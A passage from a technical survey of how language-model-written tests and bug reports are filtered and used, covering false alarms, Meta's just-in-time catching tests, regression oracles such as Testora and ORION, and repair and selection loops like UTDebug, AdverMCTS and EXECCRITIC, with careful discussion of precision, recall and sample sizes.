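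One of the real bugs looked like a false positive, and both an earlier filter based on a language model and a manual review had missed it. A driver reads a number from the user, rejects it if it is greater than 16, and then uses it as the limit of a loop that writes to a 16-element array. The check sits directly above the loop, so the code looks safe. But the driver checks the number as a 64-bit value, and the loop uses only the low 32 bits. The value $-(2^{32} - 17)$ passes the check because it is negative. Its low 32 bits equal 17, so the loop writes past the end of the array.

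In Evident, a model writes a harness, a small program that sets up just enough of the kernel to reach the suspicious line. An analyzer called Frama-C/Eva then works out every value the variables could take there and determines whether the error is possible. Evident lets each input take any value its type allows, rather than letting the model choose the values. A model might restrict the number above to the sensible-looking range from 0 to 16, and the analyzer would correctly find no error in a program that no longer contained the bug. Evident also checks that the harness hasn't narrowed the range of inputs or skipped the relevant code.

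The researchers ran the following comparisons with GPT-5.5:

| Who decides | False alarms removed, out of 160 | Real bugs removed, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| The model, as an ordinary agent (Codex) | 124 | 18 |
| The same agent, told to avoid dismissing real bugs | 123 | 11 |
| The model, in an earlier filtering system (BugLens) | 127 | 14 |
| The analyzer (Evident) | 102 | 0 |
| The model, after reading Evident's harness and the analyzer's output | 98 | 4 |
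| The analyzer, but with inputs chosen by the model and no checks on the harness | 116 | 9 |

With three other models, Evident removed between 78 and 98 false alarms and again no real bugs. Giving GPT-5.5 the final decision removed fewer false alarms and lost four real bugs. In three of those four cases, GPT-5.5 misunderstood how C handles integers and overruled an analyzer that had handled them correctly. Guo and colleagues' reviewers made a similar kind of mistake when they misread test results.

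No bugs were lost, but 40 is a small sample. If the true loss rate were 7%, a sample that size would still show no losses about one time in 18. Thirty-nine of the 40 bugs also came from a single detection tool. And an engineer using Evident with GPT-5.5 still has 98 warnings to read, 58 of them false. An attacker that writes tests should label a report it couldn't reproduce as "not reproduced", never as "no bug".

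### Real bugs that nobody fixes

A report can also pass both filters, describe a real fault, and still waste a maintainer's time. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) collected 2,457 bugs that were present in 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects at the start of 2025 and that maintainers fixed during the next 18 months. Ten models searched the old versions for bugs. The best configuration found 20.8% of the fixed bugs, and at most 8.1% of any configuration's findings matched a fixed bug.

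To learn whether the other findings were false, the researchers took 100 findings from each of nine models and gave them to a panel of model judges, each instructed to produce a proof of concept showing the bug on realistic user input. Two judges reviewed each finding, and if they disagreed, two more judges reviewed it. The panel confirmed 96% of the findings that matched a fixed bug and 84% of those that didn't.

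The AnyPoC experiment is a reason to distrust that 84%, because ordinary agents with similar instructions "confirmed" almost every false report in it. PROBE's judges are newer and two of them have to agree, but a check by the researchers is more reassuring. They graded 180 findings themselves without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel on 93% of the 131 that neither side found inconclusive. The 84% also leaves out inconclusive findings, so it is somewhat too high if many of those were false. Findings from three models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, held up clearly less often, at 64% to 73%.

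So most of the unmatched findings were probably real, but maintainers hadn't fixed them. Paina and colleagues estimate from the rate of past fixes that maintainers would fix 21% to 27% of the agents' findings within ten years, which would leave more than two thirds of the valid ones unfixed. Wrong arithmetic and comparisons made up 19% of the models' findings and 10% of maintainers' fixes, while incomplete handling of supported inputs made up 8% of findings and 18% of fixes.

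None of these valid findings is a false positive by the definition used here, since the code is wrong. But a maintainer with a hundred of them to read may not care about the distinction. Running or checking the test won't help, because neither shows what the project considers worth fixing.

### How reviews in prose compare

Reviews in prose are harder to score because they can't be run. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by turning human reviewers' comments into tests. An automated reviewer reads a proposed change and writes comments. A separate coding agent then revises the change to follow those comments, and the researchers run the tests on the result. If a test passes, the automated review presumably raised the same concern as the human.

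The reviews from four tools, including Claude Code and Codex, led to passes on 20.1% to 32.1% of the 234 tests. Together, the four covered 41.5%. These percentages are a kind of recall, measured against what humans noticed. The benchmark doesn't measure false positives on correct code, so it can't show whether prose reviews raise more false alarms than tests do.

The closest it comes is a sample of 92 comments on six of the changes. Two annotators judged 77 of the comments (84%) useful. This is hard to compare with the 56% of reports that Maaz and colleagues judged valid after their agent had run property tests, because a comment could count as useful by suggesting an improvement to code that works, whereas a bug report had to describe an actual bug. Six changes are also very few.

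Vendors publish much lower error rates. ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* quotes the company as saying that engineers mark less than 1% of its Code Review tool's findings as incorrect. Anthropic reported this figure about its own product, and it leaves out findings that engineers doubted but didn't mark. It therefore isn't comparable with results from a study in which someone checked every finding in a sample.

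### What a demand for runnable tests loses

A team could cut its false alarms by ignoring every claim that comes without a failing test. Zhang and colleagues' attempt to convert human comments into tests gives a rough idea of what the team would lose. They judged 595 of 1,313 comments specific enough to verify. A model wrote suitable tests for 481 of those, and 234 remained after the researchers dropped the ones a coding agent couldn't resolve even when given the human comment. Many of the discarded comments were questions or thanks, so losing them matters little.

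Only 42 of the 234 surviving tests run the code under review and check what it does. The other 192 search the source text for a particular change. In one case, a reviewer had asked for a database field limited to 200 characters to be replaced with a `TextField`, which has no length limit. The test looks for `TextField` in the source, so it might reject a fix that removed the limit in some other way. A system that requires a test for every concern will get over-specified tests for the concerns that don't suit testing.

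Design is the clearest example. A reviewer of a machine-learning library asked the author to detect a certain environment the same way the rest of the code did. The request was about consistency, which a test of the program's behavior can't check. The four automated tools also raised design, documentation and maintainability much less often than human reviewers did, so dropping the humans' written comments would leave those areas mostly uncovered.

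Concurrency faults differ because a test for them can exist and still rarely fail. Suppose a missing lock lets two threads interfere with each other once in 10,000 runs. Running the test 100 times gives a 1% chance of exposing the fault, and reaching a 95% chance takes about 30,000 runs. If the test fails once, the usual stability check will probably reject it as unreliable, even though a person reading the code may notice the missing lock in a minute.

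Some security faults are also hard to demonstrate with a test. If a program derives its password-reset codes from the clock, the codes look random and ordinary tests pass. To show the fault, a test must carry out a working attack that predicts a code. Other attacks need particular hardware or a second compromised machine, and a checker that rejects unrealistic set-ups may reject tests that assume these conditions.

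The boundary isn't fixed, however. Zhao and colleagues list deadlocks, in which threads wait for each other forever, among the bugs that AnyPoC found. AnyPoC also found a fault in Firefox's JavaScript engine that never produces a wrong answer. The engine compiles code for speed, but for certain strings the compiled version always fell back to a slower path. In AnyPoC's test, the same operation took 165 milliseconds on one string and 5 on another. A builder can therefore ask for a test first and keep claims that come without one in a separate, clearly labeled list, so that a real bug such as a missing lock isn't discarded with the false alarms.

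## Reporting failing tests to engineers at Meta

Researchers judged the reports in most of the studies so far, but Meta asked the engineers who had just written the code. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes tests for a newly submitted code change, runs them and filters the failures. Human reviewers then choose which of the remaining failures to raise with the engineer who submitted the change.

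The system covers hundreds of millions of lines of code, and the rules for correct behaviour are often vague or unwritten. It therefore uses the parent version, the code before the change, as its oracle.

### Weak and strong catches

Most test generators write tests that pass on the current code, and teams keep those tests to catch later mistakes. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, 2025) calls these hardening tests. A catching test fails on a faulty change, which exposes the fault before the change reaches production. Because the test fails, engineers can't add it to the test suite along with the change.

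Becker and colleagues look for tests that pass on the parent version and fail on the changed one. Such a test is a weak catch. If it fails because the change contains a real bug, it is also a strong catch. All other weak catches are false positives.

Suppose the repaired three-sum function is the parent, and an engineer submits a change meant to make it faster. On [-2, 1, 1, 1, 1] the parent returns one triplet and the new version returns it twice, so a test with that input is a strong catch. If the engineer had instead deliberately made the function return tuples rather than lists, a test that expects lists would also pass on the parent and fail on the change, but the code would be fine and the test out of date. Requiring tests to pass on the parent can't filter out such a test.

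### Two ways to generate the tests

Meta attacks only code changes that a risk model has flagged. The model resembles Diff Risk Score, which Meta also uses to help select tests and code reviewers. The attack runs overnight on spare computers and covers the previous day's changes, so an engineer may not hear about a failure until the next day.

The simpler method is called "dodgy diff" ("diff" is Meta's word for a submitted change). It treats the change as a mutant of the parent and has a model write tests that tell the two versions apart. Becker and colleagues know that most changes are harmless, but they treat each one as faulty to collect as many weak catches as possible, then rely on later filters to sort them.

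The other method tries to work out what the engineer wanted:

1. A model reads the code and the title and summary of the change, and infers its intention, such as "make three-sum faster without altering its results".
2. It lists risks, meaning ways that an attempt to do this could go wrong. One would be losing the step that skips repeated values.
3. It builds mutants of the parent that contain those mistakes.
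4. It writes tests that pass on the parent and fail on a mutant.
5. The system runs the tests on the real change and keeps those that fail.

The engineer may have made none of the imagined mistakes, so the method relies on the coupling hypothesis from mutation testing, which holds that tests able to detect simple artificial faults will also detect many real ones. HackGen relies on a similar assumption when it generates flawed programs.

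For comparison, the researchers also ran two of Meta's hardening tools on the parent versions, without showing the tools the change. One tries to cover untested lines, and the other, ACH, targets specific faults (Meta, 2025). The "coincidence" row counts tests from ACH's normal operation that failed on the change and happened to pass on the parent.

| Method | Tests | Weak catches | Share of tests | Share of changes with a weak catch |
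|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coincidence | 13,001 | 29 | 0.2% | not reported |
| Coverage tool, any test that passes on the parent | 4,499 | 89 | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Coverage tool, only tests that add coverage | 1,440 | 14 | 0.9% | not reported |
| ACH | 754 | 6 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Change treated as a mutant | 1,621 | 41 | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Intention and risks | 811 | 52 | 6.4% | 7.9% |

Across all 22,126 tests, Becker and colleagues report that the two methods that use the change produce about four times as many weak catches as hardening tests. That ratio holds against the two rows near 1%, but the gain is less than double against the coverage tool without its coverage requirement. Treating the change as a mutant caught barely more changes than that tool (4.0% against 3.6%). The clear improvement came from inferring the intention, which caught nearly twice as many changes with only about 1.3 tests for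 each.

None of these figures is a count of bugs. InfoQ's *Meta Reports 4x Higher Bug Detection with Just-in-Time Testing* (2026) describes the fourfold gain in weak catches as a fourfold gain in bug detection, which the paper doesn't claim.

Most of the generated tests also pass on the change. The two methods generated 8,797 tests in one month, and 7,987 of them passed. The researchers suggest keeping the passing tests for hardening, which gets some value from a resource-intensive search, although some of these tests may contain copied bugs.

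### Filtering the failures

A weak catch alone is almost no evidence of a change's quality. Becker and colleagues compared changes that reviewers accepted with changes that engineers abandoned, reverted or still had to revise. The weak-catch rate was 13.4% for the accepted changes and about 11% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Acceptance is only a rough guide to whether a change has bugs, but if weak catches were a useful signal, they should have been more common among the other changes.

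The system therefore scores each weak catch from -1 (almost certainly a false alarm) to 1 (almost certainly a bug). Some scores come from fixed rules. To write the rules, engineers read 600 weak catches in October and November 2025 and noted what the false alarms had in common.

| Pattern in the test or its failure | Why it suggests a false alarm |
|---|---|
| Broken mock or test data | Models often build these incorrectly |
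| Reflection, which lets a test inspect the code's internal structure | The test depends on how the code is written |
| Key-value pairs required in a fixed order | The order is usually an accident of the implementation |
| A function expected to receive a certain number of calls, or certain kinds of argument | Code can do the same job with different calls |
| A method required to stay private or protected | The model has invented the requirement |
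| Mismatched types | Engineers often change a method's types on purpose |
| Undefined variable | The change removed it, or the test introduced it by mistake |
| "Not implemented" exception | The engineer left a deliberate placeholder |
| Failed test runner or web server | The fault lies in the infrastructure |

Several of these are over-specified checks, which a rule can recognise without knowing what the code is for. But a match effectively discards the catch, so along with the false alarms, the rule could hide a change that broke an ordering the code's users rely on.

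Other rules detect signs of a real bug, mostly by comparing the failure with the purpose of the change. If the engineer was only tidying code or removing unused parts, any change in behaviour is suspicious. A value that flips from true to false, or a list that becomes empty, is also suspicious when nobody edited the lines that define it.

Google uses cruder filters for an agent that repairs code after a test fails. According to *Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026), the agent ignores tests that were already failing, tests known to be flaky, and changes of more than 1,000 lines. Meta doesn't need a separate filter for tests that were already failing, because it requires each test to pass on the parent revision.

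The remaining scores come from language models, including Llama 3.3-70B, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model is given the test, its failure, the change and the inferred intention, and rates the likelihood of an unexpected bug as high, medium or low. The system takes the median rating. A separate score measures how confidently Llama answers yes or no to the same question.

#### What the 98% means

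Becker and colleagues report that the model judges cut the human review load by about 70%, and that over 98% of the failures they dismissed were false alarms (the judges' precision). Because few of the failures were real bugs, high precision doesn't show that the judges kept those bugs. If 600 weak catches included ten real bugs, a filter that dismissed all 600 would have 98% precision and lose every bug.

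The researchers give this warning in a footnote and direct readers to the 70% saving instead. But the saving is only useful if the discarded failures contained few bugs. At a precision of 98%, about eight of the 420 discarded failures (70% of 600) could be real bugs, as many as engineers confirmed in the whole trial, though the researchers believe they discarded none.

Other evidence suggests that the scores carry a little information. The rates in the paper's appendix imply that Llama's score leaned towards "bug" for about 43% of the weak catches on accepted changes and 57% of those on the other changes. Both figures are far too high, since nearly all weak catches are false alarms, but the difference is in the right direction. On catches from the intention method alone, none of the scores leaned towards "bug" significantly more often for the changes that reviewers hadn't accepted. The evidence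 for the filters is therefore weakest for the method that finds the most, although that comparison rests on only about 120 catches.

The rules and the models also agreed no more often than chance would predict. Becker and colleagues take this as a sign that the two methods complement each other. That is plausible, because when almost all the alarms are false, two filters can each correctly dismiss a different half. But agreement would also be close to chance if one of the methods were mostly noise.

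### Asking whether the engineer meant it

Between mid-September and the end of October 2025, the team contacted 41 engineers about failures that its reviewers found convincing. Each message was a short chat question that didn't include the test. For the three-sum change, it might have read, "On [-2, 1, 1, 1, 1] this function used to return one triplet and now returns the same triplet twice. Is that expected?"

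The engineer who wrote the change can usually answer this immediately, without debugging code that a model wrote, and needs to look at the test only if the answer is no. The same question could have settled the LookupDict report.

Eight of the 41 engineers confirmed a bug, or 19.5%. Becker and colleagues judged that four of the eight would have caused serious failures in production. Of the other four, two led to defensive fixes and two ended with the author abandoning the change. (The paper gives the number of bugs as seven in one place, but 19.5% only fits eight.)

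#### What a dismissal costs

The other 33 messages were false alarms, but engineers said that dismissing one took only a few minutes. At three minutes each, the 33 dismissals would have taken about 100 minutes, or roughly 12 minutes for every confirmed bug.

The cost of a dismissal determines how much precision a system needs. Suppose a team will accept $T$ minutes of wasted time for each real bug, and dismissing a false alarm takes $c$ minutes. It can then tolerate $T/c$ false alarms per bug, so the lowest acceptable precision is

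$$\frac{1}{1 + T/c} = \frac{c}{c + T}.$$

With $T$ set at 60 minutes, a report that takes three minutes to dismiss needs a precision of only about 5%, while one that takes half an hour needs 33%. The rules therefore score failures higher when they are easy to explain. An engineer can quickly tell whether a value should have changed from true to false, but needs far longer to check a reordering of some elements inside a large data structure, so the system must be more confident before reporting the reordering.

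A builder can therefore make a mediocre attacker usable by improving the message. But the calculation leaves out the work engineers at Meta had already done, reading hundreds of weak catches to pick the few worth sending, and the interruption each message causes even if it takes seconds to answer. An engineer who gets many such questions may also start replying "yes, expected" without thinking, and each real bug dismissed this way would be counted as a false positive.

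#### How far to trust the result

Eight out of 41 is a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of real bugs is wide, from about 10% to 34%. The finding that half the bugs were severe is even less certain. Becker and colleagues expect 5% to 20% of ordinary bugs to be severe, and at 20%, a set of eight would include four or more severe bugs about 6% of the time. The system also deliberately targets risky changes, so neither percentage should apply to a team that tests everything.

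The 19.5% doesn't measure the automatic filters either, because people chose whom to contact. In November, after the 41 messages had gone out, they were still reading weak catches to write the rules. Meta also judged its own system. Its staff analysed each of the four severe cases in detail, but a code reviewer or a later test might have caught some of those bugs anyway.

Recall is unknown, because nobody knows how many of the attacked changes were faulty. The best method found no weak catch in 92% of them. Meta's system also looks only for regressions, meaning damage to behaviour that already worked, although Harman and colleagues' definition of a catching test includes faults in new features too. If a new feature is faulty, the parent has no correct behaviour to compare it with.

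Meta (2026) described the system again in a February blog post, without adding results. The post says that these tests "only require human review when a bug is actually caught". In the trial, people reviewed the failures before anyone sent a message, and about four out of five messages were still about intended changes.

### The same idea on open-source code

Researchers can make some measurements on open-source projects that Meta couldn't make, because they can look up which changes later turned out to be faulty. *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) presents Testora, which runs generated tests on the old and new versions of a Python project. When the outputs differ, a model classifies the difference as intended or unintended, based on the title, description and discussion of the change.

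Testora found a difference in 100 of 525 changes. In a separate set of 164 differences that Pradel labelled by hand, 139 were intended, so reporting every difference would have given a precision of 15%. Asking GPT-4o-mini only whether the difference was intended raised precision to 24%, with a recall of 91%. Pradel then added four questions: whether the difference mattered, whether it was random, whether the test used only public functions and whether its inputs were legal. Precision rose to 58%, but recall fell to 60%. Much of the gain therefore came from catching bad tests and trivial differences.

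Testora found 19 regressions. Pradel reported the 13 that were still present, and developers confirmed 10 of them. Testora also flagged 11 changes that had accidentally fixed an old bug. Asking an engineer a question like Meta's would work well in these cases, because the engineer would learn about the accidental fix.

Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles*, measured recall on whole changes. Their system, ORION, has a model list the behaviours a change should preserve and those it should alter, then generates tests for both lists. They tried it on 77 changes that developers had blamed for a regression and 77 that appeared clean. The counts below are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

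| System | Faulty changes flagged, out of 77 | Clean changes flagged, out of 77 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORION with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49 | 34 | 59% |
| Testora with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18 | 16 | 53% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 | 32 | 13 | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, judging from the change alone | 14 | 5 | 74% |

ORION found the most regressions, but it also flagged 44% of the clean changes. One reason may be that a single suspicious result among dozens of tests is enough to flag a change. If only one change in 20 were faulty, ORION's precision would fall to about 7%. When two of the researchers compared ORION's evidence with the regressions that developers had described, only 38 of the 49 matched at least partly. In the other 11 cases, ORION correctly flagged the change, but an engineer following its evidence would have looked in the wrong place.

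Results on new changes were much better. Fu and colleagues ran ORION on 1,459 recently merged changes to four Python projects and got 28 warnings. Later edits had already removed the behaviour behind nine. Of the remaining 19, the researchers judged nine to be bugs, and maintainers have confirmed eight. One bug reversed the node mappings returned by a function in NetworkX, a graph analysis library.

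These two results are hard to reconcile. If ORION had flagged clean changes as often as it did in the benchmark, it would have produced over 600 warnings. The benchmark changes may have been harder to judge. Still, a builder can't use the benchmark to predict how many warnings a team will receive. A trial on the team's own recent changes would give a better estimate. Fu and colleagues recommend that ORION only advise developers and never block a change, which makes its mistakes less disruptive, as Meta's short question does.

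## Using failing tests to repair or choose code

Meta sends its failing tests to engineers, but an agent system can also act on a failure automatically. It can show the failure to the coding agent, which then edits the program, or it can write many candidate programs and use the tests to pick one.

### The two loops

A repair loop works on one program at a time:

1. The coder writes a program and the attacker writes a few tests for it.
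2. A script checks the tests, for example by validating their inputs, and drops the bad ones.
3. The system runs the program on the remaining tests. If the program passes them all, the loop stops and submits it.
4. If a test fails, the coder reads the failure and edits the program, or objects to the test.
5. The system runs the edited program on all the tests. It keeps the edit if more tests pass than before, and otherwise restores the previous version.
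6. The loop returns to step 3. After a fixed number of rounds, say five, it submits the best version so far.

A selection loop leaves the programs alone and ranks them:

1. The coder writes many programs, and the system drops those that fail the examples in the problem statement.
2. The attacker looks for an input on which the remaining programs give different outputs.
3. An oracle decides which output is correct, or rejects the input.
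4. The system runs every program on the new test and updates the scores.
5. The loop returns to step 2. It stops when the attacker has failed several times in a row to find a disagreement among the leading programs, or when the budget runs out. It then submits the program with the highest score.

Selection only works if the coder has already written a correct program, while repair can produce a new one. But because repair changes the code, a bad test can do more damage.

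### What a wrong test does in each loop

Suppose the attacker tests three-sum on [-2, 1, 1, 1, 1] and wrongly expects -2, 1, 2, which no sensible program would return. In a repair loop, a correct program fails this test and goes back to the coder, which may break it while trying to make it pass. If the test is instead used to choose among candidates, they all fail it and their ranking stays the same.

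Selection loses this protection when the test's wrong answer matches the output of a faulty program. If the test expects the triplet [-2, 1, 1] twice, the faulty candidates pass and the correct ones fail. The risk is greater when the attacker looks for disagreements between candidates, because the oracle then usually picks one of their outputs, and a mistaken pick matches a faulty program.

A single impossible test does no harm if the system ranks programs by the number of tests they pass, but if the system discards every program that fails any test, it will have nothing to submit.

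### Checking an edit before accepting it

*Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (Prasad, Stengel-Eskin et al., 2025) introduces UTDebug, a repair loop designed to allow for some of its tests being wrong. For each test input, the model predicts the output eight times. UTDebug uses the majority answer as the expected output, or drops the test if there is no majority.

UTDebug generates three tests per round and shows the coder a failure from one of them. It accepts an edit only if the new program passes more tests in the whole set than the old one. Suppose a three-sum program returns duplicate triplets, and the coder tries to fix this by keeping at most two copies of each number. The new program correctly returns one triplet for [-2, 1, 1, 1, 1], but it returns nothing for [0, 0, 0], where the answer needs three zeros. If both lists are in the test set, the edit makes one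 test pass and another fail, so UTDebug restores the old version.

The researchers also trained models to write better tests, using a method called UTGen. They had a model break correct programs, then looked for inputs on which the broken and correct versions gave different outputs. They used the correct version's output as the expected one and trained the test-writing models on these examples, along with written reasoning for each answer.

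The next table gives results for Qwen2.5 Coder 32B, an open model, on 170 faulty programs that already passed at least half of the benchmark's tests. The last column shows the share of programs the model had repaired after three rounds.

| How the model wrote its tests | Input exposes the bug | Expected output is right | Both | Programs repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests, only a critique in prose | – | – | – | 32.9% |
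| From the task description alone | 25.3% | 47.3% | 11.4% | 22.9% |
| After reading the faulty code | 52.0% | 48.4% | 29.4% | 40.6% |
| After reading the code, with UTGen training | 56.1% | 59.2% | 34.7% | 45.3% |

Using tests written from the description alone was ten percentage points worse than using no tests. One likely reason is that three quarters of their inputs missed the bug. If a faulty program passes such tests, the loop marks it correct and stops. The tests didn't hurt the three smaller models, perhaps because their prose critiques were so poor that any test was an improvement.

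Removing each safeguard in turn shows that wrong expected outputs hurt repair more than bad edits do. On a broader set of 325 faulty programs, a 7B Qwen model with UTGen tests repaired 37.5%. It repaired 26.2% without the vote on expected outputs and 34.4% without the check on edits. For tests written from the description alone, removing the vote lowered the repair rate by only four points. Inputs that expose a bug tend to have answers that are harder to predict, so repeated attempts help more with them.

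Every program in these experiments started out faulty, so the results don't measure how often UTDebug breaks correct code. They probably overstate how well the method would work on code that is mostly correct.

Prasad and colleagues also used the tests for selection. The 7B Qwen model wrote ten solutions to each problem in HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, and the system chose the one that passed the most generated tests. This raised accuracy from 81.6% for a single solution to 88.0%. With tests written from descriptions alone, accuracy was 85.4%, still above the 83.5% from a separate model trained to score answers. The models are old, and stronger ones will write better tests, but the small gap between good and mediocre tests fits the idea that selection works fairly well even when some tests are wrong.

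### Looking for inputs on which programs disagree

AdverMCTS, whose error rates appeared in the discussion of precision, combines selection with a search for better programs. Both the coder and the attacker use Monte Carlo tree search, a method that builds a tree of partial plans and returns more often to branches that have done well. At each point it follows the step $a$ with the highest value of

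$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the step's estimated value and $P$ is the probability the language model gave it. $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the current point, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried this step from there. The second term shrinks as the search repeats a step, so the search eventually tries neglected steps. The constant $c$, here 4, sets how strongly the search favours them.

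One round, or rollout, goes as follows:

1. The coder extends a promising line of reasoning by one step and writes a complete program from it.
2. The program enters a shared pool if it passes up to five public tests and every attack test collected so far.
3. Once the pool holds at least two programs, the attacker picks a testing idea, such as trying the smallest permitted size, and writes several inputs. The system keeps the input that divides the programs most.
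4. An arbiter, which is the same language model with a different prompt, reads the problem and the competing outputs. It chooses the correct output or rejects the input.
5. An accepted test joins the collection. The system lowers the value of the reasoning behind every program that gave a different answer, so the coder's search moves elsewhere.

The loop stops after 16 rollouts and ranks all its programs by the public tests they pass, using the attack tests to break ties.

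This lets the system attack programs without a reference solution, but it can't find a mistake that every program in the pool shares. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs from one model often share mistakes, and here one model also writes the tests and judges the answers.

#### What the error rates count

Li and colleagues measured the 56.7% recall on 291 programs that passed the public tests but failed the hidden ones. The attack tests exposed 165 of them. The 16.1% false-positive rate covers programs that passed both the public and hidden tests. The 78.95% precision implies that about 44 of roughly 273 correct programs failed an attack test. These rates count programs that had already passed the public tests, and they don't give the share of individual attack tests that were wrong.

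A separate measurement on TACO, a benchmark of contest problems, does give that share. Of the tests the arbiter labelled, 79.9% were valid, so about one in five was wrong. When a majority vote among the programs replaced the arbiter, only 37.9% were valid. The attacker had picked those inputs because the programs disagreed about them, and programs that pass a few easy tests are often wrong on such inputs.

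Wrong labels removed most of the benefit of AdverMCTS. Using Qwen3-4B, a small open model, AdverMCTS solved 49.7% of 300 problems from APPS, another contest benchmark. AdverMCTS with majority voting solved 43.7%, and an ordinary tree search with no attacker solved 43.4%.

#### Compared with ordinary search

AdverMCTS beat the same kind of search without an attacker by 6.2 points on APPS and 7 points on TACO, where it solved 38.0% of problems. Li and colleagues' ICML 2026 slides list the APPS gain over that search as 11.0 points, but the paper's results show that 11.0 is the gain over LATS, a weaker method.

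These comparisons give each method 16 rollouts, which favours AdverMCTS because its rollouts also include the attacker's work. The researchers therefore also compared the methods by tokens used. AdverMCTS solved more problems with a similar number of tokens, and with 16 rollouts it beat ordinary search with 32 while using fewer tokens. Token counts don't include the time spent running programs, which could matter if the programs are slow.

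Better tests could still improve the results a lot. When the ordinary search could use all the hidden tests, it solved 55.3% of the APPS problems and 43.7% of the TACO problems, so the attacker achieved a little over half of the improvement that those tests would have brought.

Hiding the candidate programs from the attacker lowered the result by 3.7 points on APPS and 3.3 on TACO. This test is close to the comparison missing from the REFUTE and CodeHacker experiments, because it varies only what the attacker can read. The black-box version still kept a third to a half of the attacker's gain, probably because the system still chose inputs by running them on the candidate pool.

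Increasing the attacker's own search from one rollout to two per round raised the share of the hardest APPS problems solved from 31% to 36%, but further increases brought little improvement or made results worse. Li and colleagues suspect that a longer search optimizes too strongly for disagreement between programs and produces less reliable tests, for example with inputs that are barely legal. Ambiguous problem statements could add to the problem, because even correct programs can give different outputs when the task is unclear.

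### A separate tester for real repositories

Contest problems have precise statements and programs that fit in one file. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a repair loop for larger projects and tests it on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python repositories. Official tests, which the agent can't see, decide whether each fix is correct.

The system, from September 2026, divides the work as follows:

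1. The attacker reads the issue and the unfixed repository, but not the coder's attempt. It submits a test, the exact command that runs it, and a "behavior contract", a structured statement of the behaviour that the test is supposed to check.
2. A harness runs the test on the unfixed code, where it must fail cleanly. A crash caused by a broken set-up doesn't count. The attacker has five tries, and if all of them fail this check, the system submits the coder's first fix without any feedback.
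3. The harness freezes the accepted test and runs it on the coder's first fix. If the fix passes, the system submits it immediately.
4. If the fix fails, the coder sees up to 6,000 characters of output, but not the test's source code, and revises the fix. It may also submit a fix that still fails if it thinks the test is wrong.
5. After five revisions, the system submits the latest version whether or not it passes.

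In one example, a Django issue asked for a function to raise an error if its `real_apps` argument had the wrong type. The first fix checked the type only when the argument was truthy, so an empty list skipped the check. The attacker's test passed an empty list and expected an error. After seeing the failure, the coder changed the condition to `if real_apps is not None`, which solved the problem.

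A test can fail cleanly on the unfixed code and still check for the wrong behavior, so the researchers also ran each test on the project's own fix, without telling the attacker or the coder the result. The second column below gives the share of issues for which the attacker wrote a test that failed before the project's fix and passed after it.

| Source of the test | Fails before and passes after the official fix | Issues solved, untrained coder | Issues solved, trained coder |
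|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, untrained | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, trained to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Official tests | – | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Poor tests lowered the untrained coder's result by 3.9 points. If the coder's first fix passes its test, the coder submits it, as it would without a test. Apart from random variation between runs, the loss must therefore come from the coder changing correct fixes to satisfy bad tests. The loss would probably have been larger if the harness had not rejected some of those tests and the coder had been required to pass the rest.

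The trained pair solved 72.6%, 11.4 points more than the untrained coder alone. Training the coder added 7.1 of those points without any tests, and test feedback added the other 4.3. Tao and colleagues trained the two models separately and acknowledge that the full system uses more computation. They generated only one test per issue and reused it in three repair runs, so the average doesn't show how much the result would vary with new tests.

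Stronger models also improved. GPT-5.6 rose from 81.5% to 85.7% when it used tests it had written separately. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, it gained only 0.7 points, while the official tests would have added 11.8. The median issue in SWE-bench Pro has three official tests that must change from failing to passing, compared with one in SWE-bench Verified, so a single generated test may cover too little of the required behaviour.

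The attacker was trained only on Python projects. It wrote tests that failed before the official fix and passed after it 67% of the time in Rust and 58% in C++, but 26% in C and 2% in Java. In Python, tests from a model with a 22% success rate made repairs worse, so a builder should measure the attacker's success rate on a few dozen fixed bugs in their own code before giving its tests to a coder.

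### Why agents gain less from testing their own work

Other studies of the same benchmark found little benefit from tests. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined agents that were free to write tests at any point. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the issues and wrote new test files for 2.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.4% and wrote them for 83.6%. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote them for nearly every issue.

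These are different models, so the researchers also changed the instructions while keeping the model the same.

| Model | Instruction | Solved before, out of 500 | Solved after | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write new tests | 359 | 359 | -2.8 to 2.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write new tests | 371 | 366 | -3.4 to 1.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new tests | 317 | 304 | -6.4 to 1.2 |
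| DeepSeek V3.2 | Write no new tests | 300 | 291 | -5.8 to 2.2 |

None of the changes in the number of issues solved was statistically significant. When told not to write tests, Kimi used 49% fewer input tokens and DeepSeek used 33% fewer. But the confidence intervals include a loss of around six percentage points for both models, so writing tests may have helped. The researchers ran each set of instructions only once, and some of the software versions differed. Similar totals could also include different issues. With the revised instructions, GPT-5.2 solved 27 new issues but failed to solve 27 that it had solved before.

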